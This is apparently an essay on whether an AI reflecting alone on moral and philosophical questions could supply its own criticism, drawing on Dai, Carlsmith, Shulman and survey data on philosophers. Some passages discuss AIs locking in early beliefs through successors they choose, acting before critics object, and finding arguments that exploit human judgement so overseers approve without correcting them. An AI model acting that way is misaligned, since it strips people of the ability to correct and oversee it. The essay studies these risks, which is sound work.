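A machine may learn more from finished texts about evaluating ideas than about proposing them or updating on them. Gettier's paper attacking the definition of knowledge contains a finished proposal, and the replies contain plenty of evaluation. But these texts don't include the other cases he tried and rejected, or the change in a reader who came away with a lasting suspicion of any definition that luck could satisfy. Dai is tempted to think that a machine could learn evaluation well enough. He expects proposing to be much harder to learn because there is little training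 data for it, and updating because nobody can observe the hidden state being updated.

Developers might try to do without the other two parts by training a good evaluator and having a computer search for the arguments the evaluator rates highest. Dai thinks this might work but sees no grounds for confidence, particularly in the long run. The search would find both good arguments and bad ones that the evaluator overrates. Without updates, the evaluator would keep overrating the same kinds of argument. A community of philosophers has some protection against this because its members overrate different arguments and change their minds at different times.

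Dai wrote this in 2019. His doubt about proposing arguments looks weaker now that language models do so fluently, although their proposals may stay close to what people have already written. His doubt about updating has held up better. A model can take account of earlier arguments while they remain in the text it is working on, but in ordinary use its parameters stay fixed, so those arguments do not change how the model reasons later, once they are no longer in the text.

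One reader of the post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once their conclusions consistently matched each other and those of careful human reasoning. Dai answered that the models might all fail on classes of problems that nobody yet knows exist, and so nobody would think to test.

Dai came back to the training problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers, partly because good pictures of hands made up a small share of their training data. Developers can photograph more hands, and anyone can see when a generated hand has six fingers. Generators have since become much better at drawing hands. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, but nobody can produce more of it as quickly or tell as easily whether a model has learned to do it.

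A commenter objected that models might well learn philosophical skill from the existing literature and from human ratings. The commenter also doubted that people would hand power to AIs they knew to be bad at philosophy, since nobody would employ an AI that was bad at mathematics as a mathematician. But a bad philosopher may be harder to recognise than a bad mathematician, whose proofs other mathematicians can check. Dai said he was uncertain about many of the commenter's questions, and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. He did not claim to know that training would fail.

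### How a small error could spread

A faulty method does the most damage when the AI also uses it to decide which methods are good. For example, an AI that slightly overrates simplicity might also do so when judging methods. Carlsmith suggests that philosophers may have taken their preference for simple theories from fields with more objectively correct answers, where it has worked well. An AI that learned to reason mainly on mathematics and science might acquire a slightly excessive preference for simplicity.

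Suppose the AI tests each moral theory on ten cases. A theory gains one point for every case judgement it fits and loses a fixed number of points for every basic principle it uses. Suppose the right penalty is 0.9 points per principle, but the AI deducts 1.1. These numbers are invented to make the error easier to follow.

| Theory | Cases fitted | Principles | Score with the right penalty | Score with the AI's penalty | Score after the AI also halves the weight of cases |
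|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is good: pleasure alone | 8 | 1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| What is good: pleasure, friendship and knowledge | 10 | 3 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Promises: pleasure alone | 8 | 1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Promises: pleasure and a duty to keep one's word | 10 | 2 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the AI asks what is good in itself. The theory that only pleasure is good does badly on the case of a man whose friends secretly despise him and who never finds out, because most people think his life is worse than that of an equally cheerful man with real friends. The theory that friendship and knowledge also matter would score slightly higher with the right penalty, but the AI's penalty puts the pleasure theory slightly ahead, so the AI discards the judgement that the deceived man's life is worse. A pluralist, who thinks that several things are good in themselves, would have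 pointed out that a fifth of a point decided the result and asked where the penalty came from.

In round two, the AI reviews its method and considers why some of its judgements about cases were wrong. One explanation is that all such judgements are by-products of evolution and upbringing. Another is that some are by-products and others are insights, so each needs to be examined separately. The AI prefers the first explanation because it is simpler, and halves the weight it gives to every case judgement. An intuitionist, who thinks we can know some moral truths without deriving them from anything else, would have replied that evolution and upbringing could equally explain the belief that pleasure is good and the AI's preference for simple theories. The explanation therefore gives no reason to discount only the judgements about cases.

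In the third round, the AI turns to promises. Using its original method, faulty as it was, it would have recognised a duty to keep one's word by a comfortable margin. With case judgements at half weight, the pleasure theory wins by a tenth of a point. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that duties do not depend on results, would have brought up a secret promise to a dying friend. Breaking it might make everyone left alive a little happier, yet most people think it would be wrong. The Kantian would then have asked why such cases now counted only half as much as before.

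In round four, the AI checks how well its revised method has worked. A single principle now covers both friendship and promises, and because the AI overrates simplicity, it sees this as a great success. It concludes that case judgements add nothing and stops consulting them, so no case can count against the theory any more. A critic from almost any rival school would have said that one principle covers both subjects only because the AI discounted the cases the principle got wrong.

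The AI could undo some of this without help. If it kept a record of its original weights and used them to score the theories about promises again, it would see that halving the weight of the case judgements had changed the answer. But neither the original weights nor a saved copy of its earlier self would correct the wrong answer about friendship, because both already contained the error.

The example depends on the theories being nearly tied at the start. If the cases had heavily favoured one of them, a penalty of 1.1 instead of 0.9 would have made no difference. The AI might also have taken the close result as a reason to examine its penalty, and a reviewer that overrates simplicity can still notice a contradiction or an arithmetic error. A faulty method therefore corrupts its own review only when the review depends on the faulty habit, but some habits, such as how much to value simplicity,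 affect nearly every review. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought is sceptical that an AI's repeated evaluation of itself would work as well as it needs to. Formal models can help determine whether such errors usually grow or fade.

The critics could also be wrong. Some philosophers think that only pleasure is good, and they would say that the judgement about the deceived man should be discarded. The example stipulates the right penalty, but in real philosophy nobody can look it up. Critics would still have helped the AI by making it defend a number it had never thought to question.

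### An AI with no successors

Even a philosopher who never listens to critics eventually retires or dies, and other people then decide which of their ideas to keep. An AI doesn't have to retire or die, so if it settles a question in its first week, it can treat the question as settled for as long as it runs. No new student will hear the original arguments and judge them afresh. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders revived research areas after a leading scientist died, but an AI reflecting alone would have no outsiders to do this.

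Newcomers bring assumptions from elsewhere, and an AI doesn't acquire those just by being modest. Humans may need new generations mainly because older people have reputations to protect, though, and an AI might have no such stake in its past opinions and could drop them more easily. It would also be less likely to lose useful knowledge the way the Polar Inuit did after their epidemic.

Companies replace their leading AI models far more often than one human generation replaces another. A new model may inherit many of the old one's habits if the same company trains it on mostly the same texts, but its developers can at least test it and change how they train it. This protection would weaken if an AI trained or chose its own successor. It would presumably judge candidates by its own standards, so an AI that overrated simplicity would tend to prefer a successor that did the same.

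Later generations have been able to correct many of their predecessors' mistakes, largely because their predecessors had no way to make those mistakes permanent. Some mistakes, such as driving a species to extinction, could not be undone. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* remarks that if past civilisations could have made their values permanent, they would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. A powerful AI with no successors could similarly lock in whatever it happened to believe early on.

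Dai's hope for humanity depends on not giving anyone or anything the power to permanently derail its slow progress. In a reply, the philosopher Toby Ord largely agreed. He thinks philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have produced dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, and he would ideally let that messy process run for thousands more before humanity makes its largest irreversible choices. He is also wary of formalising the process, because a formal procedure might be more likely to get stuck. An AI that reflected by one fixed method would seem to face an extreme form of that risk.

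This is why it matters whether the AI can act before anyone objects. When the commenter on Dai's comparison with hands asked why bad philosophy is more worrying than bad economic policy, Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. A society may recover just as well from a mistaken view about what has value, as long as no one has acted on it. Philosophers had decades to argue about the verification principle, and it did little harm outside philosophy in that time. An AI might get through all four rounds of the simplicity example in minutes, and if it also had the power to act on the result, critics might not hear of its reasoning until after it had acted.

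### Whether anyone needs to build such an AI

Carlsmith thinks there is no need to put an AI in this position. He distinguishes the AIs he wants from "sovereign AIs", his term for AIs that people would trust to reflect and alter themselves without limit, then pursue the resulting values as hard as possible. Trusting an AI that far might require its philosophy to be extremely close to ours. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions, do not go rogue, and strengthen the human institutions that will have to deal with hard philosophical questions later. In his view, humanity needs to handle the next few steps well but does not need to know in advance every step that follows.

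He also proposes that people first build AIs for tasks that don't demand very human-like philosophy, including much of the research on making AI safe, and then use those AIs to prepare for the harder questions. To teach and test philosophical reasoning, he suggests training on good human examples, having skilled people judge arguments they could not have produced themselves, and using AI to help with the judging. He would also let AIs reflect, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see what happens. If all this works, the AI never reflects alone on anything that matters, so the argument's second claim fails.

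Carlsmith allows that it may not be possible to postpone some questions. Advanced AIs could be in a position to manipulate people even while helping with the research meant to make later AIs safer, so they would need a sound idea of manipulation from the start.

Dai replied on 30 January 2026 that the essay underemphasized the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy standard to check it against. An AI may also look competent at philosophy without having learned all the parts that matter, or without having learned them in time. He was underwhelmed by the results so far from scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise AIs more capable than themselves) and expected these methods to have particular trouble with philosophy.

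His most serious objection is that human evaluation does not seem safe against "superhuman optimization power". A very capable AI that searches for the arguments people will rate highest may find ones that exploit weaknesses in human judgement. People would then approve its conclusions without correcting them. Even in constant conversation with humans, the AI would be close to reflecting alone, because its critics would believe whatever it had found a way to make persuasive.

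Carlsmith offers a partial answer. He argues that a concept such as honesty only has to withstand as much pressure as an AI puts on it, and that an AI trying to be honest puts less pressure on the concept than one trying to be as honest as possible. The same might apply to human judgement. An AI that offers its best argument and then listens to the reply is less dangerous than one that searches millions of arguments for the most convincing. But training on human ratings rewards whatever people rate highly, so developers would have to keep the first kind of AI from becoming the second. Neither writer has shown how much pressure human evaluation can withstand before it fails.

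Dai also worried that AIs could overtake humans in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that by then it would be too late to stop. He later added that the AIs might avoid this outcome if they realised that they were bad at philosophy and saw this as a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this kind of insight by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence itself.

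## The case that an AI can supply its own criticism

An AI that realised it was bad at philosophy could stop and ask for help, or it could try to find its own mistakes. The argument that reflecting alone is dangerous assumes it would mostly fail to find them, but an AI differs from a lone human philosopher in ways that might make up for the missing critics. It has read the objections of every major school, it may have less reason to defend what it said before, and it can return to a question with no memory of having answered it.

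### An opponent for every argument

Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from those who believe them, since few of us argue well for a view we reject. A language model is better placed to do so, because its training texts include the work of Kantians, utilitarians, pluralists and many smaller schools, and it can write a competent case for any of them on request. The AI that overrated simplicity could have simulated a pluralist, who might well have questioned its penalty for extra principles, as a real one would.

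Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, complains that philosophers with as many as two dozen colleagues to talk to now prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". He considers exchange with other philosophers essential to the work. One of his readers, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, replied that much of the work is "combinatorial mapping", in which a philosopher takes a claim, tries one kind of objection after another until one succeeds, and then looks for a version of the claim that escapes it. Behaviourists, for example, held that to be in pain is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and Putnam answered with imaginary "super-spartans" who feel pain but never show it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because it is largely mechanical and the main obstacle is the number of combinations. Fifty theories and two hundred kinds of objection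 would give 10,000 pairs to try, which is too many for a philosopher but not for an AI.

An AI does seem able to supply its own criticism where logic settles whether an objection succeeds. An AI that patiently tested Frege's Basic Law V with odd conditions would very likely have found the contradiction that Frege missed for nine years.

In philosophy, somebody has to judge whether an objection is any good, and when an AI reflects alone, it both raises the objection and judges it. Suppose the AI has already halved the weight it gives to judgements about particular cases. Its simulated Kantian brings up the example of a secret promise to a dying friend, and the AI gives the example half weight, just as it would have without the simulation. A real Kantian could reject that answer, say so in print and win over other readers, whereas the simulated one stops arguing when the AI decides that the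 debate is over.

A thinker can also know an objection without being persuaded by it. Carnap knew Quine's attack on the idea that some statements are true by meaning alone, and he never accepted it. Carlsmith similarly worries that advanced AIs may be able to predict how people would reason without reasoning that way themselves. Carnap's refusal did limited harm because other philosophers also read Quine, and many were persuaded. When an AI reflects alone, nobody else is there to take up an objection that fails to persuade it.

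Some objections may also depend on experience. Kaufman asks how a language model could help anyone understand things it cannot feel or care about. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar worry, that an AI unable to feel pain might not see why pain is bad, and answers that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if moral reflection requires consciousness, people could have conscious AIs do it. The current models' agreement shows that they can state the judgement, but not how firmly they would hold to it against an elegant theory that implied the opposite.

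A simulated expert may also lack some of a real expert's sensitivities. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that human experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they might not be aware of. A model can presumably learn some of these from published texts, but in a new kind of case, a real expert may react to a feature that the literature hasn't yet described.

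### Critics with no side to defend

If Mercier and Sperber are right, people judge their own arguments too leniently, which is part of the reason they need critics. An AI may not share this bias, since it has no career to protect and no students who depend on its old opinions.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, said in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when the most reasonable view is that a claim is 70% likely, people who find it convenient will think and talk as though it were certain, and their opponents will act as though it had no chance. An AI trained only for accuracy would have no motive to do either. Shulman expects this difference to matter most on questions that the data don't settle, because those leave the most room for bias.

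Human judges are also inconsistent. Matthew Braham, who commented on the Daily Nous piece, had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mark one question from his ethics exam. Claude wrote model answers from his lecture scripts, drew up a marking scheme, and applied it to 49 papers. Braham thought Claude marked better than he had, because he had missed things, gone through lenient and harsh spells, and favoured neat handwriting. This is one teacher's impression of one exam question, but it is easy to believe. However, the standard came from Braham's own lectures, so Claude's more consistent marking would not have corrected any errors in them.

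People also need critics for reasons unrelated to taking sides. Popper's Crusoe recorded the stars late by the same amount every time. The delay didn't come from vanity, and he had no way to notice it. An AI that deducts 1.1 points per principle instead of 0.9 could be impartial between theories in every other respect and still get the same wrong answers.

Taking sides can even be useful. Gettier wanted the standard definition of knowledge to fail, and Kitcher had a rival theory to promote when he looked for flaws in Salmon's. An AI could recover some of this benefit by telling a copy of itself to attack a conclusion as hard as an opponent would, though the copy would still share the original's sense of which attacks are worth making.

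It is also unclear whether an AI would be impartial. Training on human ratings may incline it towards conclusions that people like to hear, and experiments can test whether models judge their own answers too leniently.

### Restarting and blind review

The most distinctive argument for self-criticism is that an AI can do things no person can, such as returning to a saved state from before it heard an argument and starting again.

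This offers a direct way to deal with a problem Rawls conceded, that the course of reflection can affect its conclusion. Three arguments can come in six orders, and an AI could run through all six from the same starting state. If it ended up valuing only pleasure in four runs and valuing friendship as well in the other two, it would know that the order was influencing the result. With ten arguments there are over 3.6 million orders, so it would have to try a sample of them. It could also leave out one argument at a time. If the conclusion changed only when a particular argument was missing, that argument would deserve a closer look.

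An AI can also review its own work blind by giving an argument to a fresh copy without revealing who wrote it or which conclusion the original favours. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive people to get them to judge their own arguments as strictly as a stranger's, and many noticed the deception. An AI could set up the same conditions for itself at any time, although a copy might sometimes recognise the style.

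Finally, an AI could work through the same question many times, starting from different intuitions or using different rules for weighing them. If it reached the same conclusion every time, that conclusion would seem much less likely to be an accident of where the AI began.

These methods may not provide an independent check. Ludwig Wittgenstein writes in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He describes a man who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time and tries to check by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the picture cannot confirm the memory if nobody can test whether the picture is correct. He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

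The remark is part of Wittgenstein's argument that a private language, one whose words refer to sensations only the speaker can know, is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, every reading of that argument is controversial. The newspaper comparison does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because a false report in the paper would appear in every copy.

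A second copy has some use, since it would reveal a smudged figure or a missing page. Wittgenstein may also be too strict about the timetable. A memory of the hour and a memory of the page can fade separately, so their agreement is some evidence. Similarly, restarting should catch mistakes that vary from run to run, such as slips and effects of order, but not those that recur in every run. If the AI deducts too much for extra principles each time, all six orders may lead to the pleasure theory, and the agreement will make it more confident in the error. Changing the starting rules helps only if the AI varies the faulty rule, and it then still needs a standard for choosing among the results.

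In section 267 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who tries to justify the dimensions of a bridge by load-testing the material in imagination. He thinks this is only imagining a justification. But engineers now rely on load tests run on computers, because people have checked the formulas against real steel and concrete. People might similarly come to trust a simulated critic if its objections matched those of real critics on arguments that were new to it.

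### Competence by default

In *Can AI do philosophy?* Bentham's Bulldog gives a more general reason for optimism. Evolution selected people for reproducing, which favoured general intelligence, and philosophical ability came as a by-product. People now know, for instance, that logical positivism is false. Building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might produce philosophical ability in the same way, and more reliably, because developers would be aiming for clear thinking. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so progress could be fast once many capable AIs are working on it.

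Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. Even if they only improved along the same lines, they should eventually resemble extremely sharp human philosophers and formulate objections better than the best philosophers do today. That would probably not settle the hardest questions, on which human philosophers are far from agreeing, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would still lead to better decisions than people would reach by default.

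The essay concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent. An AI with bad starting points would then keep the same errors in a more consistent form.

Another weakness of the comparison with evolution is that evolution produced humans who could do philosophy together. The logical positivists were highly intelligent, but it took Berlin, Church, Quine and others to show what was wrong with their verification principle. The human record is therefore better evidence of what capable reasoners achieve with critics than of what one achieves without them.

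### The ladder of evaluators

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a way to train philosophical ability beyond the human level:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and try not to reward agreement with their own views.
2. Developers modify the AIs to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. These AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
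4. Developers use several different AIs as graders and look for conclusions on which the resulting lines of AIs converge.

The ladder depends on people and AIs being able to recognise philosophy that is better than what they can produce. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading British moral philosopher, did very good work than to do work as good. If the same holds at every level, each generation can pick out reasoning slightly better than its own.

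One reader who replied on Forethought's site did not find this obvious. Schwitzgebel gives a reason for doubt when he warns philosophers about checking text an AI has written for them. He says that nodding along to a finished text is very different from producing one, because it is easy to let an approximate word pass once it is on the page. Readers may approve of well-written bad philosophy as easily as they approve of good philosophy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises the same difficulty for tools meant to improve people's thinking. A forecast turns out right or wrong, but it is hard to say what makes a conceptual clarification clarifying and not just satisfying.

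Grading for competence instead of agreement doesn't remove the problem, because philosophers disagree about what competence is. One grader may admire an AI for sticking to a simple theory despite awkward cases, and another may mark it down for the same thing. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case step-by-step improvement could lead to several different philosophical views.

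Human philosophers correct only the first generation of AIs. AIs grade the later generations, and if the first graders overrated simplicity, they will have trained their successors to overrate it too. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and no later generation can repair a failure, the chance that sound standards survive ten generations is only about 60%. Defenders of this process would say that later generations can repair failures because they are supposed to be better philosophers, but the faulty grading makes it uncertain whether they are better.

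### Shulman's plan

Shulman's proposal brings in a check that the other arguments lack. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising of all. Put together from the essay and from Shulman's own account to 80,000 Hours, it has these steps:

1. Write several sets of rules for reasoning, which might differ, for example, in how strongly they prefer simple theories. Shulman's own examples include stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, and asking whether an argument would still seem good if it favoured the other political side.
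2. Train an AI to follow each set.
3. Test the AIs on questions with answers that people can check, such as problems in mathematics and science, and forecasts.
4. Choose the rules that do best. They should be few and simple, so that nobody can hide the answers they want inside them.
5. Train an AI to deceive people while keeping to the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
6. Try the system on hard questions with little evidence. Could it have forecast quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900?
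7. Ask it the questions that nobody can check.

An AI that had gone through this would not have relied only on its own standards, because steps 3 and 6 would have tested its answers against the world. The plan would also correct many moral views indirectly. Shulman points out that the divine right of kings rested on the factual claim that God had given monarchs a mandate, and that opponents of admitting women to professions argued, absurdly, that women did not want to enter them. A reasoner with good habits about evidence would have rejected these premises.

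The plan assumes that good reasoning carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. Shulman has some evidence that a single rule can help across many subjects. He says that only around half of the studies in prestigious scientific journals may replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeat the work get the same result. Some journals now have a rule of accepting studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and so far these studies seem to replicate about as often as they should. But all of these studies use data, so they show only that the rule carries over from one empirical subject to another.

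Preferences about theories may not carry over so well. Suppose that simplicity is a slightly better guide in physics than in ethics. An AI that deducts 1.1 points per principle might then answer 92% of the test questions correctly, and one that deducts 0.9 might answer 90%. Under the plan, the first AI would be selected, and it would dismiss the judgement about the man whose friends secretly despise him. Testing on science would have rewarded a stronger preference for simplicity than is right for ethics. Two AIs could also score equally on every test and still disagree about the deceived man, since no forecast depends on whether his life is worse.

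Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, but doubts that anything else would offer more assurance. In the replies on Forethought's site, one reader answered that people could use careful argument to adjust for the differences. The replies also include a suggestion to add philosophical questions whose answers people already feel sure of. This would help with clear cases, but somebody has to choose them. If the logical positivists had compiled the test in the 1930s, an AI would have lost marks for taking metaphysics seriously. The reader who proposed adjustments also saw this difficulty, noting that calling an answer right presupposes a view about philosophical method.

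### What would have to be observed

An AI can supply its own criticism only if it can find errors in its standards as well as slips in applying them. Developers could test this by training a model to overrate simplicity slightly, then letting it reflect, with unlimited restarts and simulated opponents, to see whether it finds and corrects the error without a hint. An unaltered model put through the same process should end up valuing simplicity about as much as before. If both models came to value simplicity less, reflection would only be shifting their views in one direction, not correcting the planted error.

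For an AI to supply its own criticism, its simulated critics would have to raise objections that are not already in its training data, and it would have to accept the good ones. A model trained only on texts from before 1936 could read Ayer's version of the verification principle. It would be impressive if its simulated critics came up with Berlin's objection that any nonsense counts as meaningful under this version. It would be stronger evidence if the model began as a convinced positivist and then gave up the principle, but rejected equally persuasive objections that were unsound.

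The ladder would need graders who can tell better philosophy from worse at levels above their own, even when the worse work is more polished. Shulman's plan would need rules that work best on one kind of question to keep their advantage on kinds that weren't used to choose them. Researchers could test the rules on such questions, ordered by how much feedback they allow, from next month's weather to the causes of a war. If the advantage held steady across the whole range, researchers could reasonably expect some of it to remain in ethics. If it shrank towards zero as feedback became scarcer, an AI's success at forecasting would be a poor reason to trust its judgement about the deceived man.

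## The case that human philosophy corrects too little for the loss to matter

An AI would not need to pass any of these tests if the critics it lacks were of little use. Suppose human philosophers make a hundred serious errors of method and their critics remove only five. An AI that made the same errors and had no critics would be left with a hundred instead of ninety-five, and it could make up the difference by reasoning a little more carefully than people do. If critics remove eighty, the AI would have to be a far better philosopher than people are to end up with only twenty errors, as they do.

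Nobody knows how much error human philosophy corrects. People who think it corrects only a little usually point to how few things philosophers agree on. Kaufman says that credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject, and that theories keep coming back after supposed refutations.

### How far philosophers have converged

David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), makes the case more carefully. He thinks philosophy does make progress, but that philosophers have not converged on true answers to their big questions to the extent that mathematicians and natural scientists have. By convergence he means an increase in agreement over some period. One measure of agreement he suggests is Krippendorff's alpha:

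α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people would disagree half the time by chance on a yes-or-no question. An 80–20 split then gives a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.36, and a 60–40 split gives only 0.04, barely above the 0 expected from tossing coins.

Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert published 23 in 1900, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Russell discussed a set of philosophical problems in a 1912 book. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of them, and they have come close on almost none.

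The best data on what philosophers now believe come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). In 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed its survey. About 80% of them called themselves analytic philosophers, so the results are weak evidence about other traditions. On what makes actions right, 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter, with some choosing more than one.

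Thirty of the questions also appeared in a 2009 survey with 931 respondents. To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 respondents from similar departments in 2020.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an external world and scepticism about it is wrong | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| There is no god | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 62.8% |
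| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Classical logic | 51.6% | 39.8% |

Support for classical logic fell by almost twelve points, but support for its rivals rose by less than two. Most of the difference came from more people skipping the question or giving some other answer, perhaps partly because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views. So even the largest change in the table was not a move towards a new consensus.

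Chalmers argues that philosophers fail to converge because nearly every argument for a positive answer to a big question has a premise that opponents can easily reject. Opponents who dislike the conclusion often work backwards to find which premise they need to deny, then deny it. The usual result is disagreement between more sophisticated versions of the same views.

Chalmers also discusses a suggestion by Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen that humans are not clever enough for these questions. If so, an AI might gain much more from its greater intelligence than it would lose by having no critics. Chalmers mentions that artificial beings might one day answer what we cannot, but he considers it an open question whether intelligence is the obstacle. Humans turned out to be just clever enough for a huge range of scientific questions, so they may be just clever enough for philosophy too.

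### Why agreement is an imperfect measure

Philosophers can come to agree without correcting anything. As Chalmers notes, a theist will see the profession's drift towards atheism as regress. Agreement may also depend on who enters a field. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers could not tell whether studying the arguments makes people religious or religious people choose to study them, and they do not claim that majority opinion is a guide to the truth.

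Philosophers can also correct mistakes without agreeing more. One reader who replied to Kaufman pointed out that philosophers once argued about whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. People made so much progress on these questions that they passed to the sciences, and so they now look less philosophical. Chalmers partly accepts this explanation but replies that the new sciences often leave the original question open. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body. Maslen (2024), in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, concludes that we cannot currently say whether it does.

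Social correction does not require philosophers to converge on the truth. Critics can correct a mistake by getting rid of it, even if they don't agree on what should replace it. Shan (2022), in *Philosophy doesn't need a concept of progress*, gives the example of logical empiricism, the broader movement that grew out of logical positivism. It dominated the philosophy of science in the first half of the twentieth century, but philosophers later abandoned it without reaching a new consensus on questions such as how scientific theories change. This was a step backwards by the standard of convergence, but if logical empiricism was mistaken, critics removed a large error.

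Shan also argues that philosophy, unlike science, is not fundamentally a collective enterprise, because philosophers are used to working individually and need less division of labour. This might suggest that an AI would lose little by working alone. But the logical empiricists could write their books individually and still depend on other people to find the errors in those books.

Optimists often say that philosophy progresses by ruling views out. Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, and the great majority of the suggestions were arguments against a specific view. One targeted simple utilitarianism, which seems to imply that a surgeon should kill a healthy person if the organs would save enough others. Many utilitarians now answer that people should usually follow rules with good results instead of calculating case by case. The argument eliminated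 a crude version of the theory, but a better version survived. Jimenez-Cordero, replying to Kaufman, counts such eliminations as results, because philosophers now know which formulations fail and why.

This is real correction, but it is piecemeal. If every version of a theory relies on the same faulty habit, such as overrating simplicity, critics can eliminate one version after another without correcting the habit. Some eliminated views also keep their supporters. Almost sixty years after Gettier's paper, 23.6% of those who answered the relevant question in the 2020 survey still analysed knowledge as justified true belief. This is a better example for Kaufman than functionalism, which he calls a "dead letter" that enthusiasm for AI has revived. Functionalism was already the most popular theory of consciousness in the survey, with 33%, two years before ChatGPT came out.

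### Whether philosophers change their minds

Dai has complained that philosophers underestimate how hard philosophy is. As an outsider, he sees them propose solutions to ancient problems with great confidence, and rarely criticize their own ideas for long or change their minds because of someone else's argument. Ethicists are a partial exception, since they sometimes express uncertainty. He asked academics how often they had heard a colleague admit that a favourite solution had serious problems and that the question was harder than it had seemed.

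Two academic philosophers gave him different answers. One thought such reversals were fairly common but seldom appeared in print, and cited Salmon and Putnam, who changed his mind about scientific realism and other basic questions in metaphysics. The other thought few of their friends had ever dropped a project because they decided it was the wrong approach, but had personally left a research programme on linguistic meaning after losing confidence that it was much better than its competitors.

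Putnam changed his mind unusually often, so his case doesn't show what most philosophers do. The survey gives broader evidence, because some people answered it in both 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers measured the "swing" towards each view, which is the change in its support relative to the average support for all views on the same question. Among these people, most swings were under two percentage points. The largest swing was on the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The share who would divert it fell from 74.8% to 67.4%.

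Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the impression that philosophers do not often change their views. But a swing measures only net change. If thirty people give up physicalism and thirty others adopt it, sixty people have changed their minds and the swing is zero. The results therefore show that repeat respondents rarely moved together in one direction, but many of them could still have changed their views.

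Newcomers seem to account for some of the changes in the profession's views. Support for a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, rose in the comparable departments but fell slightly among philosophers who took both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between these two shifts to younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. It is harder to tell whether the younger philosophers are correcting a mistake or following a fashion.

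The survey also found that professional training does not stop the order of questions from affecting philosophers' answers. In a variant of the trolley case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who would not push him, 83.6% of those who read the original case first would divert the trolley, compared with 67.1% of those who read the footbridge case first. The order in which philosophers met the arguments of their field may also affect their views.

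### How communities create errors

So far the sceptic has argued only that critics remove few errors. Communities can also produce errors that their members would not have made on their own, and an AI reflecting alone might avoid some of these.

Prestige is one cause of weak error correction in philosophy. Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths made the distinction unpopular for decades. Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students. Where people train still seems to matter a little. In the 2020 survey, philosophers with British doctorates were somewhat more likely to hold that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts, a view that Timothy Williamson of Oxford had made prominent. The correlation is weak (0.2), and British students may simply have heard better arguments for the view.

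People can also mislead each other when nobody is famous. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can reach a false consensus through what they called an informational cascade. For example, philosophers might judge an argument one after another, each with a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

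1. The first philosopher has nothing else to go on and follows her impression.
2. The second also follows his own impression. If it conflicts with the first verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that he trusts himself.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third philosopher should join them even if her impression is the opposite, because two impressions outweigh one.
4. Her verdict therefore tells the fourth philosopher nothing new. He is in the same position as she was and should also join, and so should everyone after him.

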